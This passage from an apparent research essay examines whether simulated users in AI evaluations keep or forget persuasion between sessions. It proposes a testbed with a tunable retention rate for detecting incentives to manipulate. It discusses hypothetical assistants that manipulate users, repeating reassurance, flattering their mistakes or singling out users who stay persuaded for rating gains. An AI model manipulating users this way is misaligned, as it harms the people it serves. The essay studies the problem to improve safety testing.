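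A language model's internal settings normally stay fixed while it simulates Nora. Everything particular to her is in the text the model receives: a description of her, the conversation so far, and perhaps notes from earlier weeks. If the developer does a full reset, starting every Sunday from the description alone, last week's reassurance has no effect because the text contains no trace of it.

If the developer instead includes the transcript of every earlier Sunday, January's reassurance is still there word for word in December. Models don't always make good use of very long texts, so an old passage may lose some influence. That loss depends on how much text has accumulated rather than how much time has passed, so a simulated Nora might lose a good deal during an afternoon of chatting but loses nothing by staying away for a year.

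Summaries and memory stores fall between these extremes. If a program condenses each conversation into a few notes, and one records that Nora no longer worries about her savings target, the change lasts as long as that note; without such a note, it is gone by the following Sunday. Retention depends on what the summarizing model writes down, and developers usually design these systems to save space or keep useful facts rather than to imitate human forgetting. MemoryBank, a memory system described in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), is a partial exception. Its memories fade along the forgetting curves that Hermann Ebbinghaus published in 1885, unless they are important or the system uses them often. But those curves describe how people forget what they have learned, and people may return to an old opinion at a different rate.

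The argument so far is inferred from how simulated users work, but some evidence supports it. The simulated user in *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) is given only its current task and a persona description, and has no long-term preferences that an assistant could change. *Stable Personas* (2026) reports that models playing a persona describe themselves consistently from one conversation to the next, as expected if each conversation starts from the same description. Within long conversations, however, strong and moderate personas show less and less in how the models talk. A simulated user's behaviour can therefore drift without any manipulation, so a test needs a comparison run with an assistant that doesn't manipulate.

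At the other extreme, models remember text far better than people do. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models. People could repeat back about seven digits on average, while every model managed twenty. Telling the models to imitate a person or reminding them that human memory is limited made little difference on most tasks. Showing GPT-5.4 how real participants had done helped only when the examples came from the same task.

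The models scored more like people when they could keep only four short notes and had to answer from those. But they often cut a list of digits short, which was not typical of people. When they were only reminded of human limits, they tended to give a list of the right length with one or two wrong digits in the middle, which was not typical either.

These tasks took up to an hour and tested recall rather than belief. Nora could forget the reassurance and still feel less worried about her savings, or she could remember it perfectly and have gone back to her earlier view. So a simulated user with a human-like memory would not necessarily keep its opinions for the same length of time as a person.

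Deleting the persuasive lines from Nora's transcript may not imitate forgetting either, because most of their effect might remain. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral, safety and political questions, had them debate or read, and then asked again with the accumulated text still in their context. In one test, Grok 4 read conservative books after the researchers had blanked out up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each question. It still changed its answer in 83% to 90% of cases. The test had only about 30 cases, and the models were answering as themselves, not playing users.

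### How simulated users give way

A simulated user also has to change by a realistic amount in the first place. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 argue with people over several turns and asked for their belief after each of its messages. About half of the people barely changed their belief. The others changed theirs a lot early on, then drifted partway back before the conversation ended.

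Language models playing the same role were much too easily moved by repetition. A persuader that only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false" at every turn moved the simulated users further, on average, than GPT-5's arguments did. On a question about government censorship of the internet, one simulated user went from 0.03 to 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1 under bare repetition, but stayed at 0.03 when GPT-5 argued with it. The researchers ranked six persuaders, five of them leading AI models, by how far they moved a simulated user. Bare repetition came second with one version of the simulated user and first with another.

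The comparison assumes that people would mostly ignore bare repetition, which seems reasonable. An assistant trained on simulated users who are swayed by repetition could learn to tell Nora over and over that her savings are fine. This tactic would get high ratings in training but might only annoy her.

Simulated users can also be too resistant. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) took WildChat conversations in which the assistant had challenged or endorsed a user's belief, and compared the user's next message with a simulated one. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. A simulator based on a GPT model pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

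That simulator responded mainly to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a mistaken position, the simulator disputed it 58% of the time, compared with 12% for real users. A test with this simulator would greatly understate how rewarding it is to flatter people about their mistakes. But another GPT-based simulator and two based on Claude distinguished challenges from endorsements about as well as people did. Huang concludes that developers should measure this for each simulator.

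In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), simulated users also changed their opinions more often than people did, but in smaller steps. The study paired each of 391 people in the UK with simulated counterparts played by six models. Each counterpart received the person's initial opinion, background and personality scores, then read the same three Reddit comments. Over many weeks, an assistant could learn from such users that constant gentle pressure works, even though most real people would have kept their opinions.

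Five of the six models showed no consistent bias toward either side, but their predictions for individuals were still off by an average of 0.64 to 0.82 steps on a five-step scale. The sixth model's were off by 0.90. When the models had to guess people's initial opinions from their profiles, all six failed, and they also failed to predict the final opinions. So if a simulated Nora is reset to a description of her age, job and personality, she returns to the model's guess about her views, which may be far from the real Nora's initial views.

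Pohl and colleagues also found that the models generally favoured neutral answers. In a long simulation, this could look like forgetting. If the assistant had talked Nora from strongly supporting a savings target to opposing it, a drift toward neutral would look like partial recovery, although the drift would not depend on her old view. The researchers warn of "simulation drift", in which each round's errors become the next round's starting point. They tested only one round, so it is unknown how quickly the errors would build up.

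Models also respond to different arguments than people do. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compares the two using an online forum where people confirm whether a reply changed their view. The models gave too much weight to signs of credibility and too little to emotional appeals. They were harder to persuade when they judged the exchange as observers instead of playing the person, so a developer can change the result by rewording the simulator's instructions.

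*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) describes a more direct check on 1,035 conversations between people and AI. Models' predictions of how far each person's belief would shift correlated with the actual shifts at about 0.3 to 0.5, but were systematically wrong about the size of the shifts. If a simulator correctly identified the most effective reassurance but showed twice its real effect, it would double g, the reward that the change adds later. In the earlier example with c = 3 and g = 1, this would lower the retention needed to make manipulation worthwhile from 0.75 to 0.6.

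### The missing delayed test

None of these results shows how long a simulated user keeps a new opinion. Moore and colleagues measured belief during and just after a conversation, and they leave the question of how long the change lasts to future research. Geng and colleagues also measured changes immediately and say that researchers still need to find out whether they decay. A limited search found no study that applied the same persuasion to real and simulated users, repeated the question after a delay, and compared how much of the change was left. In such a study, the delay for the simulated users would itself be simulated.

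*BeliefShift* (2026) is a benchmark of 2,400 series of conversations with a suitable timetable. Each series has 10 to 50 sessions, with simulated gaps of at least 24 hours between them. But telling a model that a day has passed doesn't make its opinions fade. The model would have to estimate how far a person would have recovered by then, and Wang and colleagues' results give little reason to trust it to imitate forgetting on request. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) recommends that simulators represent how experience and the assistant's actions change a user. To test manipulation, simulators also need to represent how those changes wear off.

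### How each error affects a test

If simulated users reset fully between conversations, a test cannot detect any incentive that depends on a later conversation, however long the episode. An assistant could behave perfectly in thousands of these conversations and still benefit from reassuring real people, who remain partly reassured afterward. The test remains valid for tactics that raise the rating on the same day.

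Carrying the full transcript forward usually makes manipulation look more valuable than it is, because the simulated users never change back. But the bias can reverse when the assistant contradicts itself. Suppose it tells Nora in January that her savings are on track and in March that they never were. A simulated Nora with the full transcript can quote the January claim and give a low rating, while the real Nora may not remember it. Perfect memory preserves distrust and evidence of lies as well as persuasion, so it could make this tactic look less valuable than it is.

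### A testbed with its own rate of forgetting

A better test would store the induced change as a number outside the text. Let m be how far Nora has moved from her original standard, so that m starts at 0. On Sunday, the program estimates how far the assistant's answer would move her and adds that amount, Δ, to m. It calculates her rating from the quality of the review and the new value of m, and a language model puts her reaction into words. Before the next Sunday, the program applies the forgetting:

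next week's m = ρ(m + Δ)

The program has already applied the forgetting, so the language model doesn't have to simulate it. Each session must start without the earlier transcript, or old reassurance in the text could still influence Nora. Facts such as her income and bills can carry over in a separate record that contains none of the assistant's opinions.

Moore and colleagues have built much of what this requires for a single conversation. Their simulator breaks each message into claims, uses them to update a small network of related beliefs, and then has a language model write a reply that fits the updated beliefs. Unlike ordinary simulated users, it changed its beliefs less in response to bare repetition than to GPT-5's arguments. GPT-5.4 rated its conversations 81.3 out of 100 for human likeness, compared with 80.0 for conversations with real people and 64.7 for those with an ordinary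 simulated user.

A high score from another language model is weak evidence of realism. When the researchers compared the simulators with particular people's outcomes, the average error was 0.143 for the new design and 0.145 for the ordinary one. They call this a pilot result, and it covered only one proposition. The design is useful here mainly because it keeps the simulated user's belief separate from its words, so adding forgetting between sessions would take only one multiplication.

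The value of ρ should be estimated from data on people. The one-month follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that people keep about 40% of a change after a month. At a constant rate, that means keeping about 81% from one week to the next (0.4 to the power 7/30). The table shows how much of a 10-point shift would remain at each of the next four weekly sessions.

| Later session | Full reset (ρ = 0) | 40% a month (ρ ≈ 0.81) | No decay (ρ = 1) |
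|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8.1 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 4.3 | 10 |
| Total | 0 | about 24.1 | 40 |

Suppose a 10-point shift adds one point to each later rating, and the assistant loses three points on the first Sunday by producing it. After four more sessions, the assistant is down 3 points overall with a full reset, down about 0.6 at the calibrated rate, and up 1 with no decay. A developer who used carried transcripts would conclude that an assistant trained on five-week episodes has an incentive to manipulate, although it has none at the calibrated rate.

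The developer should change only ρ across the three versions, keeping the same simulated users, starting opinions, assistant memory, number of sessions and credit horizon, and should train a fresh copy of the assistant in each. If the assistant manipulates even at ρ = 0, it is probably because manipulation raises the rating within the same conversation. If it manipulates only at ρ = 1, the incentive depends on users who never forget. If it manipulates at the calibrated rate but not at zero, that would be evidence that a realistic amount of lasting change is enough to make manipulation worthwhile.

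Before relying on the results, the developer could check that the simulated users resist mere repetition and push back about as often as real users do. The calibration also needs checking over the right period. On a weekly schedule like Carrillo and colleagues', researchers could measure a week's retention directly by asking the same opinion question at the end of one session and the start of the next.

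### How far the calibration can be trusted

The monthly retention figure of 36% to 42% is fairly precise for the experiment it comes from, and corresponds to about 79% to 82% a week. How the change fades within the month is less certain. If 55% of it disappears before the next session and the rest fades slowly, as in the earlier two-part example, the four weekly values are about 4.4, 4.3, 4.1 and 4.0. They total 16.8 instead of 24.1, although both versions leave about 40% after a month.

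Over a longer test, the order reverses. Over 43 weekly sessions (about ten months), the constant rate gives a total of about 42 and the two-part version about 113. The two-part version also fits the ten-month follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, which the constant rate does not. A developer should therefore fit the whole curve to the period of the test. Conspiracy beliefs, which hardly recovered in two months, would need a rate close to 1.

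People's experiences between sessions matter too. Nora might spend the week reading about debt, or following people who tell her that budgeting is pointless. The simulated participants in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) can change their beliefs and choose which sources of information to follow. A testbed could let simulated users make a similar choice of sources between Sundays, but the developer would have to avoid counting the same loss twice, since the human follow-ups already reflect whatever people read in the meantime.

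A more serious problem is that averages can hide differences between groups. In Moore and colleagues' experiment, the mean movement was 0.039 in the group that barely changed and 0.437 in the other. A simulated user set to the overall average of about 0.23 would resemble neither group. The amount of change people retain could vary just as widely.

Suppose 40 out of 100 users keep the whole change for a month, while the other 60 lose it before the next session. Average retention after a month is still 40%. With the figures used above, the assistant gains 1 point over four later sessions by manipulating one of the 40, and loses 3 by manipulating one of the 60. If it can't tell them apart, it loses 1.4 points on average per user it manipulates. If it can, it gains most by manipulating only the 40. A testbed that gave all 100 users the same weekly retention rate of 81% would show a small loss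 for every one of them, so it wouldn't reveal the incentive to manipulate the 40.

An assistant may well learn to tell users apart, as the ones Williams and colleagues trained did. Matching the users' visible behaviour would not alone rule this out. For example, Carroll and colleagues' learned model of recommender users misestimated how well a manipulative feed suited people's undisturbed preferences.

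To test whether the assistant targets users who stay changed longer, a developer could give each simulated user a different retention rate while keeping the average at the human value. In one version of the test, the assistant would receive background notes with clues about who stays changed, and in the other those notes would be shuffled among the users. If the assistant manipulated the long-retaining users more with accurate notes than with shuffled ones, that would show it was seeking them out. To choose a realistic spread of rates, researchers would need to question the same people several times after a conversation, because a single follow-up can't distinguish lasting change from chance variation in a person's answers.
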